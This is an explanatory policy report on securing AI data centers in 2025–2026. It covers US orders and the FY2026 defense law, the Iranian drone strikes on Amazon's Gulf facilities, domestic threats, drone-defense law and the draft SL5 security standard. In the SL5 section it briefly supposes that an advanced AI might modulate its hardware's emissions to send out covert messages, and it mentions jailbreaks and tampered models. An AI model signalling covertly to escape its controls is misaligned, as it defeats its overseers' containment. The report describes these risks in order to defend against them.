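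The order defined security broadly enough to include theft, tampering and disruption. Its "lab-security measures" were steps against unauthorized access and against threats to a data center's operation or the integrity of what it stores.

The order did not contain the standards, so it is hard to judge how strict the leases would have been. The AI Safety Institute, a small federal body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was to choose from existing standards and write further guidelines for training frontier models. The Defense Department had a year to issue regulations on protecting the computing hardware at its sites, with penalties for violations, and the Energy Department was to impose essentially the same rules at its own sites. These requirements would not have applied to a company that built on private land.

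### July 2025: faster permits and a plan for high-security sites

President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, almost six months before the hardware regulations were due. He did so in one sentence of Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The rest of that order aims to speed up projects to build AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, or the power equipment, chips and other components they depend on. It directs agencies to shorten environmental reviews for these projects, open federal land to them and help pay for them through loans, grants or tax incentives. A $500 million commitment from the sponsor is enough for a project to qualify.

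The order addresses security only in passing. The Defense Department may lease land on military bases "subject to security and force protection considerations", and agencies must identify sources of financial support in a way consistent with national security. It does not mention model weights or require companies to meet any security standard. An agency may still write such terms into a lease, but the president no longer requires it to.

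The administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), from the same month, has much more on security, mostly about the government's own use of AI. It recommends that the military and the intelligence agencies have special data centers able to resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". RAND reserves SL5 for protection against much the same attackers. The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST would work with industry to write new technical standards for these sites. The plan sets no date for the standards and does not suggest requiring commercial sites to meet them.

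The plan proposes that agencies work with leading private developers to protect their technology from hackers and disloyal employees, and that DHS set up a center through which operators of critical infrastructure could share warnings about threats to AI systems. It also recommends keeping hardware and software from foreign adversaries out of the power and telecommunications equipment behind AI. One recommendation on availability covers only the Defense Department, which would sign agreements giving it priority access to cloud computing in a national emergency. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the plan is not formally binding on agencies or companies.

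### The Gladstone report and its evidence

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), published in April 2025, was a prominent source of worry about foreign equipment. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the U.S. government on AI security, wrote that American AI data centers were open to both sabotage and espionage. They based the report on a year of work and more than 100 interviews with intelligence professionals, former special forces soldiers, AI researchers, data center executives and others. In November 2024 they also toured a data center that housed AI hardware for one of the largest cloud companies, and brought former special forces operators to look for weaknesses.

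One of the operators estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component of such a site. Asked how long repairs would take, the data center's head of security replied, "A year? Six months at least." The paper values the facility at $2 billion, about 100,000 times the cost of the attack. The published version leaves out the component and the method at the request of the people who described them, but it says that simple, cheap additions to the building would block the least expensive versions of the attack.

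This estimate is two people's untested judgment of one site. The long repair time is still plausible, because buyers wait years for many of the large electrical parts that a data center needs. Even limited damage could cause a long outage if the owner cannot get a replacement. According to the paper, China makes many of these parts and could quietly delay shipments at a critical moment.

Harris and Harris also argue that a supplier could plant a weakness before the equipment arrives. They say the vast majority of transformer substations contain Chinese-made components that could serve as back doors. They are equally worried about baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor a server's temperature, power and memory and keep working when the server is switched off. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70% of them, so a compromise of its chips could do widespread damage. They expect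 Chinese intelligence to target ASPEED but cite no case in which it has compromised the company's chips. A former intelligence official told them that the only sure defense was to control the whole supply chain, from the mine to the installed part. Harris and Harris concede that perfect security is impossible, and they estimate that bringing production home would take years.

The report's claims about espionage go furthest beyond the public evidence. It describes all the leading American AI developers as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party). It also repeats a claim that insiders made to Harris and Harris in an earlier investigation, that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. RAND knew of no leading model taken in a break-in. Both accounts could be true, since companies may hide thefts or miss them, but outsiders cannot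 check anonymous statements. The public cases that Harris and Harris cite include a former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets to Chinese firms, and Chinese state hackers who obtained a Microsoft key that opened customers' data. Those cases show that China has both the interest and the skill, but neither involved the weights of a leading model.

Perrigo's TIME article *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes two incidents that officials and data center operators had recounted to the report's authors. In one, attackers stole intellectual property from a top American company's AI data center. In the other, an attack on a particular component failed but would have shut down a site for months if it had worked. The article identifies neither company. A former OpenAI researcher had also described two weaknesses that would let a state steal model weights.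 One had been reported on the company's internal chat and then went unaddressed for months. OpenAI replied that the claims "appear outdated". Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who had no part in the report, agreed with its general direction. He pointed out that criminal gangs had already broken into the chip designer Nvidia, and that Chinese intelligence is far more capable.

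The report's claims about incentives are better supported. Harris and Harris found no consistent security framework across data centers and observed that builders and operators mostly do what their contracts with users require. One former OpenAI researcher offered what they called a guess, that the company's leaders understood the danger but expected only a light penalty from the government, whereas they would lose everything if they fell behind their rivals. Edouard Harris told TIME that waiting could leave dozens of sites as "stranded assets" that nobody can bring up to the necessary standard. If he is right, a large customer has the most influence before construction begins, when it can still put its demands into the design.

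### What the defense law for 2026 requires

The military is the United States' largest buyer of security-sensitive technology, and Congress used that buying power in the NDAA for fiscal year 2026 (Public Law 119-60), signed on December 18, 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) summarizes four sections of the law that concern AI security or data centers.

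| Section | Who must act | Task | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Defense Department, with other agencies | Set a cybersecurity policy for all AI the department uses | The department |
| 1513 | Secretary of Defense | Write cyber and physical security standards for AI the department acquires, and put them into contracts | Companies that develop, deploy, store or host that AI under contract |
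| 1531 | Secretary of Defense | Ensure that plans for data centers on military bases consider energy and usage needs | The department |
| 6601 | Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by foreign states | Nobody |

Section 1513 matters most for private data centers. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) defines the technology to be protected as an AI system that the Pentagon acquires and everything associated with it, including source code, model weights, training data and the methods used to build it. The standards must address disloyal staff, counterfeit parts, poisoned data, tampering, theft and accidental exposure, and set rules for continuous monitoring and incident reporting. Congress evidently had theft and tampering in mind, and the list does not mention power cuts, cooling failures or other outages. The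 Pentagon could add them, since the framework is supposed to cover "all relevant aspects" of security.

The standards are to become stricter as the harm from a theft grows. The top tier covers the most capable models, those likely to interest the best hackers, and must protect them to a level similar to that of national security systems, the government networks that handle intelligence and military command. The Pentagon is to build on its existing programs, in particular the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, under which defense contractors prove that they protect sensitive information. It must also weigh the security benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow AI down. Even RAND's experts disagreed about defenses at the top level, so officials have a lot of room to decide how demanding that tier will be.

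Section 1513 also sets no date for finishing the framework or changing the contracts. The framework must contain its own timetable. The only fixed deadline required the Secretary to update the congressional defense committees on progress within 180 days, or by June 16, 2026. The department could meet that deadline without completing any standards. The section does not require the department to publish the update, so companies have to rely on the Pentagon's consultations with industry to learn what is coming.

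Section 1512 governs the department's own conduct. The policy it requires must cover many of the same dangers, including poisoned data, counterfeit parts and unauthorized access, as well as jailbreaks, in which a user prompts a model in a way that bypasses its restrictions. *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), written by the AI safety organization Apollo Research shortly before the law was final, predicted that the policy would include standards for testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems. It also described the two sections as a defense against an insider or intruder who alters a model so that it works against its users. The department needs such rules because someone inside it could tamper with a model that was intact when the contractor delivered it.

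Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, doubted that the Pentagon would carry out all of the law's cautious provisions in the spirit Congress intended. The department's AI strategy accepts "the risks of imperfect alignment" in order to move faster, and it created a board to remove anything that slows AI down. Kraus considered cybersecurity an exception because Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth had made secure use part of the department's definition of responsible AI. The board may still affect section 1513, since many of the measures RAND recommends, such as two-person approval, slow people down.

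Another part of the law, the Safer Skies Act, could help protect against physical attacks. It lets trained and certified state and local police take certain defensive measures against drones that credibly threaten critical infrastructure or certain other places. A rural data center would still need such a police force nearby.

### The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act

Section 6601 directs the NSA's AI Security Center, which Congress had written into law a year earlier, to write guidance that developers are not required to follow. According to the Congressional Research Service, the guidance is to identify weaknesses in cybersecurity and in the AI supply chain. The NSA both breaks into foreign networks and protects the government's most sensitive ones, so it knows more than any company about how state hackers work.

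The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, introduced in the House in June 2025, had already proposed this idea. It would direct the same center to write an AI Security Playbook, a guide to protecting advanced AI from theft. The guide would cover where data centers and developers are vulnerable, which components or knowledge would help a foreign rival most, and how to detect and respond to attacks. Senators Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced a Senate bill with the same name in 2026, after section 6601 had become law.

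The House bill and section 6601 overlap heavily, since both rely on the same center and both produce advice. Section 6601 is broader in that it names sabotage as well as theft. The House bill goes further by requiring the NSA to consider whether some levels of security are out of reach unless the government takes a substantial part in developing or overseeing the most advanced systems. The NSA would also have to describe what a project to build them in a highly secure government environment would involve. Neither the Congressional Research Service nor Apollo Research lists such a task under section 6601.

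That study is the most useful thing a similar Senate bill could add. RAND expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach SL5, but no agency has had to state publicly what help it could give or when a company should ask for it. A public statement would also help skeptics of government involvement, who could then argue about a specific proposal. The rest of the bill would mostly repeat an instruction that the NSA already has. The bill lapses unless Congress enacts it by January 3, 2027.

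### How far a contract can reach

The case for working through contracts is that customers already set most of a data center's security requirements, so the Pentagon can do the same without a new regulator or a law that covers every AI company. It can refuse to buy from suppliers that fall short and pay for protection that commercial customers would not buy. Leading developers want its business. Kraus notes that the military's own AI platform, which Hegseth announced in December 2025, offers models from Google and xAI. If a big cloud company changes a standard building design to satisfy the Pentagon, its other customers may also benefit.

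The objection to these rules is that they cover only defense suppliers. Section 1513 places no requirements on a developer without a military contract, however valuable its models are. A supplier may also have an unreleased model that is better than anything it has sold to the government and is probably the one a spy would most want. The definition seems to exclude that model because the department has not acquired it.

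Even a model that the Pentagon has bought may be only partly protected. A developer might sell a model to the military and also serve it to the public from ten rented sites. The military copy of the weights and the ten public copies would be identical, so a thief would target the worst-guarded site. The definition in section 1513 covers the weights of any system the department acquires and does not distinguish between copies, which suggests the standards could apply to all eleven. But the section also requires the standards to be "narrowly tailored" to what each contractor does, and an official worried about cost could apply them only to the military copy. The contract would then protect the Pentagon's service from tampering but do almost nothing to prevent theft of the weights.

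Applying the rules everywhere also carries risks. RAND doubted that ordinary cloud services could meet SL4, so a strict rule might force a developer to move its entire public business off them. The developer could instead turn down the military contract, or sell the Pentagon a separate, weaker model and keep its best one outside the rules.

Section 1513 may not cover the building's owner either. It binds companies that have an agreement with the Defense Department, and a landlord who leases a data hall to a cloud company usually has none. Unless the department makes its contractors pass the terms on to their own suppliers, the standards will not bind the landlord, who hires the guards and maintains the cooling.

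## March 2026: The strikes on Amazon data centers and the physical threat

The AI security provisions of the 2026 defense law deal mainly with theft and tampering. Ten weeks after it became law, Iranian drones shut down Amazon data centers in the Gulf, and some of the data in them was permanently lost. American and Israeli strikes had killed Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei, on February 28, 2026, and Iran was retaliating against Gulf states that host US bases. The Stack, a technology news site, wrote that the drone strikes appeared to be the first physical attack on a data center of one of the largest cloud companies.

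### What Amazon reported

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, divides each of its geographic regions into "availability zones", groups of data centers that back one another up. Its region in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has three zones. At about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time on March 1, or 4:30 p.m. in Dubai, "objects" struck a data center in the second zone and started a fire, according to a company notice quoted by 404 Media. Firefighters shut off power to the building, including its generators. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defense institute RUSI, identifies the weapons as Shahed drones. It places the strikes before sunrise, but Amazon's own log is the better source for the time.

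By early March 2, Pacific time, the third zone had failed too, and TahawulTech reported that customers could not start new servers anywhere in the region. Amazon also reported trouble in one zone of its Bahrain region at 8:56 a.m. local time on March 2, and at first attributed it to a "localized power issue".

Amazon first mentioned drones about 36 hours after the first strike. According to its notices, which the outage tracker Pingoru copied in *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), drones hit two facilities in the UAE directly and another struck close to a facility in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the structures and disrupted the power supply, and in some cases the water used to put out the fires did further damage.

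The failures affected most of what customers rent from Amazon, including servers, file storage, databases and the console that controls them. Amazon worked on file storage and one of its databases first, because many other services depend on them. It tried to restore them with software changes while the buildings were still out of service. Fortune (2026) reported outages in banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app went down, though the bank blamed a regional IT disruption and did not name Amazon. Montgomery told Congress that millions of people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi lost access to transport, food delivery and financial services.

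Amazon's estimated recovery time for Bahrain grew from "many hours" to "at least a day" on March 2, and to several months by April 30. On September 15, Amazon gave up on restoring any data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in the UAE's second zone, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026). It was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. Most customers had already moved elsewhere. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* notes that Amazon has not disclosed how much data it lost or how many customers lost data.

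Outage trackers can mislead readers about how long the outage lasted. Pingoru lists the Bahrain incident as resolved on April 21, after 50 days, although the region was offline on that date. MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), the log of a database company that runs on Amazon's cloud, also marks the incident "resolved" in its last entry, on September 3, but MongoDB explained that it did this only to tidy its status page.

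### How many sites, and why Iran attacked them

The strikes of early March damaged three sites. Amazon reported that two were hit directly and that the third, in Bahrain, was damaged by a strike nearby. Published counts differ mainly in how they treat the Bahrain site. Montgomery counted two Amazon data centers, Fortune wrote that drones or missiles had struck three, and CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers* gives two plus a third in Bahrain.

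More attacks followed in Bahrain. Amazon confirmed a new disruption on March 24, without giving an exact location, according to Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026). On April 1, Bahrain's interior ministry reported a fire at an unnamed company's site after an Iranian attack. A source told the Financial Times that Amazon's operations had been damaged, according to Pattanaik's *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (2026).

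Tom's Hardware recounted that the United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire on June 17, but it collapsed in July. Iran then claimed to have hit Amazon facilities in Bahrain with missiles. ICTbusiness, citing the conflict monitor ACLED, reports two strikes on a site in Askar, on July 18 and 21, and one on a site in Zallaq on July 24. Iran published satellite images of the damage, and OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show* summarizes a Bloomberg review of independent European images that supported the claim. The region was already offline, so these strikes probably affected repairs more than service. Because Askar and Zallaq are separate places, the total for the war is at least four sites. It is unclear whether either was also the site damaged in March.

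Iran gave more than one reason for the strikes. In March its Fars news agency wrote that Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain facility to find out how such centers supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. Amazon described a strike near the facility, so if Iran was aiming at it, the drone missed. The US military uses Amazon's cloud, and Fortune reported that this included running Anthropic's model Claude for some intelligence functions. The strikes' effect on that work is not publicly known, though Montgomery testified that they failed to degrade American military capabilities.

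The later statements were broader. bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026) reported that the Revolutionary Guards, the ideological arm of Iran's military, threatened 18 technology companies on March 31, accusing them of helping to kill Iranians. Two days later, the Guards announced that they had "destroyed" Amazon's center in Bahrain in retaliation for assassinations, according to China Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026). Their July statement, which NDTV carried, again cited Amazon's work for the US military. A company that sells to both a government and the public can evidently expose its civilian customers to attack, even if their data is stored in a different building from the military's.

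### Why losing one building is survivable

Amazon keeps the zones of a region far enough apart that one fire or power cut does not affect two of them, but within 100 kilometers of each other so that data can travel between them almost instantly. Chan (2026), in *Iran’s revenge*, quotes Mike Chapple of the University of Notre Dame as explaining that other data centers can take over from a lost one, and that work shifts between them every day without anyone noticing. If several fail together, the rest may not have enough capacity for all the work.

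If a region has *n* equal zones and loses *k* of them, the remaining zones can carry the whole load only if each zone was at most (*n* − *k*)/*n* full beforehand. With three zones, the limit is 67% for the loss of one and 33% for the loss of two. A three-zone region that is 60% full could lose one zone and run the other two at 90%, but if it lost two, the load would be 180% of the last zone's capacity. To survive the loss of two of its three zones, a company would have to pay for three times the capacity it uses.

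Many databases keep three copies of their data, one in each zone, and accept a change only if a majority of the copies confirm it. This prevents two parts of the system that lose contact with each other from recording conflicting versions. But a database that has lost two zones may stop accepting changes even though a complete copy survives, because one copy out of three is not a majority. MongoDB advised its customers to add copies in another region to restore the majority.

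Events in the UAE followed this pattern. Montgomery testified that the first strike did not substantially disrupt services, but the second did. The undamaged zone kept running, though some of its services suffered because they relied on systems in the two damaged zones. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* concludes that the standard recovery plans failed because two zones were lost at once, and the plans assume that only one will be.

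Bahrain at first lost only one availability zone (AZ), so customers there had more time to move their data. On March 3 Amazon urged them to copy it to other continents. The region stayed partly usable until late March, when MongoDB found that it could no longer change its customers' databases there. By April 1 the region was not operational, and nobody could move data out of it. Customers who had followed Amazon's advice in the first three weeks kept their data. Amazon later wrote that the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand".

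Customers are responsible for keeping backup copies in a distant region, and these cost extra. The law may also require some customers to keep their data in the country, which rules out the regions that Amazon recommended in the United States, Europe and Asia. Even well-prepared companies depended on Amazon's repairs. Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026) describes how a software company restored a read-only version of its service on March 2, as the Amazon tools it needed for the move began to work again. Bloomberg Government found that companies have also had few chances to rehearse such a move under real conditions.

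The disruption was mostly regional, unlike that of Amazon's October 2025 outage, but no software fix could undo the damage.

### What an interrupted training run costs

A cloud service handles millions of separate requests, so if some servers fail, it can send the requests to others that still work. In a training run, thousands of chips work on one calculation. They combine their results after each step, and normally none can begin the next step until all have finished. One failed chip can therefore stop the rest until engineers replace it or restart the run without it.

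Moving the run is also difficult. The developer needs another large group of suitable chips on a fast network, with the training data already there or on its way. Few companies keep that many chips idle. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports a remark by the head of an Amazon partner firm that people don't realize how scarce computing capacity for AI is.

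Suppose a power failure stops a run on 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each. Each idle hour costs $200,000, so three idle days cost $14.4 million. The developer also has to repeat any work done since the last saved checkpoint. The table adds the cost of the idle time to the cost of the repeated work.

| State of the checkpoints after a three-day stop | Chip time lost | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The latest is one hour old | 73 hours | $14.6 million |
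| The latest is one day old | 96 hours | $19.2 million |
| None survives, 60 days into the run | 63 days | $302.4 million |

Frequent checkpoints thus protect completed work but don't reduce idle time. They also have to be stored at another site, because if the only copies are in the building that burns down, the developer starts again from the beginning, as in the last row. However, keeping a copy elsewhere gives thieves a second target.

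A training run with recent checkpoints loses little more than the hours a brief stop lasts, so Bloomberg Government's claim that even the slightest disruption can have long-term consequences for the training of AI models seems exaggerated for such runs. A long outage could cause much larger losses. The data center that Harris and Harris visited in 2024 expected repairs to one key component to take at least six months. At $200,000 an hour, six months would cost about $880 million, though the owner would presumably move the chips long before then. Who bears the cost depends on the contract. Amazon suspended billing in its damaged regions, so a tenant in that position would stop paying but still lose the time.

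### Threats in the United States

In the clearest recent case of violence in the United States, someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis official who had backed a local data center, Bloomberg Government reported in April 2026. *Securing the Stack* (2026), from the American Security Project, a Washington research institute, reports that protesters and anti-AI groups have launched homemade explosives at outdoor equipment such as generators, and that intelligence agencies have warned of worse attacks. It gives no dates, places or damage for the explosives attacks, so their number and severity are unclear.

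Most opposition is peaceful. Residents have voted out council members over data center deals, and some towns have banned the buildings. Daily Caller News Foundation's *New Republican Legislation Could Be Arming BlackRock-Owned Data Centers* cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which only 33% of Americans supported building AI data centers rapidly. This opposition is a political problem for the industry, and counting it as a security threat would group peaceful objectors with the person who fired at a house.

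Intruders and employees are a more familiar danger. Industry surveys cited by the American Security Project found that breaches by insiders were five times as frequent as breaches by outsiders. Security firms have also found people who got into data centers without permission, but operators rarely report this because no law requires them to. Federal law also doesn't require background checks for staff at AI data centers in general. In one survey, the share of professionals who called physical security a leading threat rose from 40% in 2024 to 61%. This rise in concern may partly reflect the news from the Gulf.

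Attackers can also target a data center's power supply. Gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, in December 2022 left about 45,000 customers without electricity, some for days. In August 2025 a federal judge sentenced the neo-Nazi leader Brandon Russell to 20 years in prison for conspiring to attack substations around Baltimore. Data centers draw power from the same kind of equipment, though neither case involved one. The more exposed targets may be miles from the site, on land the operator doesn't own or guard.

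Water is a similar weakness, at least for sites that use a lot of it for cooling. Dave Wulf, a former DHS official, told Bloomberg Government that an attack on a water system or a substation could take down a data center that hospitals, banks and pipelines rely on. Hackers carried out the relevant known attacks on water utilities, and they can also target a data center's own cooling and power controls.

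Drones are the newest worry. At a conference on May 5, 2026, Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, asked how owners would protect data centers worth $50 billion to $75 billion, and said he feared domestic terrorism with a $3,000 drone. BlackRock is part of a group that agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers, so he has a financial interest in the issue. Fink did not cite an actual attack, but in November 2024 the FBI arrested a Tennessee man on charges of planning to fly explosives into a Nashville substation by drone. A small drone would carry much less than the military drones that hit Amazon's data centers, and could probably do serious harm only if it reached fragile outdoor equipment.

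### What physical protection can stop

Amazon's sites in the Gulf had guards, fences, cameras and alarms. Chan observed that these keep out intruders and were never meant to stop missiles. Most protective measures work against only one kind of attack.

| Protection | What it can stop or limit | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the fence and the building | Intruders, who take longer to cross it, and much of the blast from a vehicle outside | Drones and missiles |
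| Barriers, guards and locked entrances | Burglars, vehicles and trespassers | Employees with valid access, and anything that flies |
| Walls and screens around outdoor equipment | Thrown objects, gunfire and small drones, if they are strong enough | Military weapons |
| Generators, fuel and water on site | Cuts to the outside supply, until reserves run out | Fire or damage on the site itself |
| Cameras, radar and other detection | Nothing directly, but staff get time to respond | An attack that is faster than the response |
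| Spare capacity in another region | The effects of losing a whole site or region | Theft, since there are more copies to guard |

Distance and barriers are cheapest when the builder plans for them from the start, because an owner cannot easily move a fence outward once neighbors have bought the land. Harris and Harris reported that inexpensive additions can still help existing buildings. Bloomberg Government reports that some operators have bought robot dogs, but these guard against intruders, and outdoor equipment may need a wall more urgently.

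How long a site can run on its reserves depends on how much fuel and water it can store. A diesel generator burns roughly 0.07 gallons per kilowatt-hour, so a site that draws 100 megawatts would use about 7,000 gallons an hour, or half a million gallons in three days. Estimates of a large site's daily water use range from the International Energy Agency's 725,000 liters to the American Security Project's upper figure of 5 million gallons, or 19 million liters. A three-day supply could therefore be about 2 million liters, which would fit in a few large tanks, or 57 million, which would require a reservoir. Some operators are building their own substations so they can guard the equipment, but the line that feeds the substation remains exposed. In the UAE, on-site generators could not help the burning data center because the firefighters had to switch them off.

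Little of this helps against a military attack. Brian Levine, a former federal prosecutor, told Bloomberg Government that a data center could do very little to protect itself from a bomb dropped by an F-16. A country can try to shoot the weapon down, or the owner can put the servers out of its reach. The UAE was considering underground data centers in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

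Capacity in another region is the only measure in the table that works no matter what destroys the first site, including a flood or a hurricane. It is also by far the most expensive. The American Security Project estimates that closing the gaps by 2030 would take at least $2 billion for cyber and physical defenses and at least $500 billion for additional AI computing. A full duplicate of the 100,000-chip cluster in the example would cost about $1.75 billion a year at $2 per chip per hour. That is as much as 122 three-day outages would cost, so no developer would pay for it just to keep a training run from stopping. A duplicate makes more sense for services that hospitals or the military cannot do without, or if the spare chips do less urgent work that the owner can interrupt in an emergency.

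### Who may bring down a drone

The owner of a data center may not shoot down a drone above it. Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, and destroying an aircraft is a felony even over one's own property. Jamming a drone's radio signal violates a separate communications law. Guards may use cameras or radar to watch for drones and may call the police, but detection can be illegal if the equipment intercepts the signals between a drone and its pilot.

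A drone above a data center may also be there lawfully. Where no flight restriction applies, a hobbyist or journalist who follows the ordinary flight rules can generally fly over the building. In 2016 Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to set up a process for operators of certain fixed sites, such as power plants and refineries, to request restrictions on drone flights overhead. Such a restriction binds pilots and makes suspicious flights easier to recognize, but it doesn't give the site's owner the power to stop them.

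Several federal agencies are allowed to bring down drones, mainly to protect their own facilities and missions. The Safer Skies Act, part of the 2026 defense law, extended some of this power to state and local police when a drone threatens critical infrastructure. A large AI data center could well qualify as critical infrastructure, but a small site might not, because its loss would do less harm.

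The difficulty for a rural site is responding in time. A drone flying at 40 miles an hour covers two miles in three minutes, and the nearest officer with the right training and equipment may be in another county.

The Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act would let private owners respond themselves. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced it in the Senate, and Representative Matt Van Epps, a Tennessee Republican, introduced an identical bill in the House in 2026. The legislation lapses on January 3, 2027, unless Congress enacts it. The Secretary of Homeland Security would decide which sites qualify, and Cotton told the Daily Caller News Foundation that large AI data centers could be among them. Approved owners could use jammers, nets, projectiles or directed energy, but only against a credible threat to the facility. The department would oversee access to the equipment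 and set the training.

Christabel Randolph of the Center for AI and Digital Policy objects that the bill would give the government's power to destroy aircraft to companies with "profit motives, competitive interests, and minimal public accountability". She also warns that some counter-drone systems detect and classify drones automatically, and might bring one down without a person deciding to. The sponsors' case is strongest where police are far away, because only a guard at the site could act within three minutes. But the guard would have to work out in the same three minutes whether the drone carried a bomb or a camera, and a mistake could drop wreckage on a neighbor or jam the signals of an unrelated aircraft.

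## March to July 2026: A data center standard against state attackers

Fences and drone jammers do not stop a spy who wants to copy a model unnoticed. In March 2026, the month of the first Gulf strikes, a group of security specialists published a draft standard for data centers that face this kind of attacker. Two years earlier, RAND had described SL5, the top level of its security scale, but considered it unattainable. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out much of what a company would need to build, buy and organize to reach that level. The draft is version 0.1 and appeared as a preprint in May.

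### The task force and its deadline

Members of the SL5 Task Force, which began work in March 2025, wrote the draft. The task force is a project within the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology and brings together AI labs, chip makers, data center operators and government representatives, according to the institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. About 100 people work on its technical side. The draft thanks Anthropic's deputy security chief, OpenAI's security chief and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, among others, and notes that they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

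The task force wants labs to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, starting in 2028 or 2029. It is not asking them to adopt SL5 now. It mainly has in mind a lab that is close to automating AI research. Such a lab would get more of its value from models that do research in-house than from selling access to them, and a rival state would have strong reasons to steal or sabotage those models.

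The deadline may be too late. OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, and Anthropic's chief executive wrote in January 2026 that AI might be only one or two years from building its successor on its own. The Institute for Security and Technology itself thought that, without a special effort, SL5 would probably arrive only after automated research.

### How the standard builds on the federal catalog

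Thiergart and colleagues wrote the standard as an addition to NIST SP 800-53, the catalog of security controls that federal agencies use. Many of these controls are general requirements with blanks for each organization to fill in. One, for example, requires two people to authorize certain actions but lets the organization choose which ones. The standard fills in some of the blanks and adds guidance, so a company that already follows the catalog can see what SL5 would change.

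It does this for 43 controls in 10 of the catalog's families. Eleven concern networks and encryption, and nine concern the supply chain. Purchasing and system integrity have five each, access to information has four, and physical protection and staff vetting have three each. Permitted software, device identification and the company's insider threat program have one each.

These 43 come first because they take years to prepare. An owner cannot easily add shielding to a finished building. A chip maker has to include security features before it sends the design to the factory, so a lab that waits until the chip is on sale can no longer influence the design. Meeting all 43 would still not be enough for SL5, which also requires most of the controls in existing high-security rules, such as those for cloud services that hold the Defense Department's secret information. The plan is to map those controls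 in later versions.

The standard lists availability among its goals, but nearly all of its 43 controls deal with theft and tampering. None covers backup power or cooling, although the underlying catalog has controls for both. The standard also offers no way to serve the public from an SL5 site, because the protected network has no outside connection.

### The main controls and the attacks they answer

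Computers emit faint radio waves and leave traces on the power line, and a well-equipped listener can work out some of what they are processing from these signals. The standard therefore puts all protected hardware in "Red Zones", rooms that follow an appropriate subset of the rules for places where US intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive material. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier with radio shielding, and equipment conditions the power supply. Nobody may use a wireless device inside, and there are no windows unless safety codes require them.

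Under the draft, the racks that hold the most sensitive models need a second shield that weakens signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. This is partly a precaution against the model itself, since an advanced AI might deliberately vary the machine's emissions to send messages. The draft leaves open whether the racks need that much shielding.

**Break-ins.** Every entrance to a Red Zone has two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind someone else. After an alarm, guards must arrive within 15 minutes if the sensitive material is locked in approved containers and within five if it is not. A running server is hard to keep in a locked container, so the five-minute limit presumably applies to a working data center. A rural site could meet that limit only with its own guards.

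**Tapped cables.** The draft requires all traffic that leaves a Red Zone from the systems holding the weights to run through hardened or alarmed conduits, even if it is encrypted. The intelligence agencies' own rules require this only for unencrypted traffic. Traffic between two sites must also pass through two encryption devices in a row, made by different companies, so that a flaw or back door in one does not expose the data. The devices block all traffic when they fail, which protects secrets but interrupts work. The draft does not settle how to provide backups.

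**Remote intruders.** The SL5 network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to any outside network. It contains smaller "Weight Enclaves", which hold the model weights and every system that reads them directly. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in the enclaves, so researchers cannot write code and run it there immediately. As RAND had proposed, hardware at the boundary limits how fast data can leave. This should make copying a model impractically slow, even if nobody notices the attempt.

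The draft lets each lab set the limit and suggests ways to work within it. The enclave could discard the model's intermediate reasoning and send out only the conclusions. The protected model could also send out only the plan for an experiment, which a weaker model outside would carry out.

Each enclave must fit inside one facility, and no network may link it directly to another enclave. Anything too large for the limit travels on encrypted drives. This rule could make it impossible to train one model across several sites, because the chips normally combine their results after every step. The paper suggests one possible workaround, which it calls speculative: in one type of training, the sites could exchange results once a day by courier. It asks readers for better ideas.

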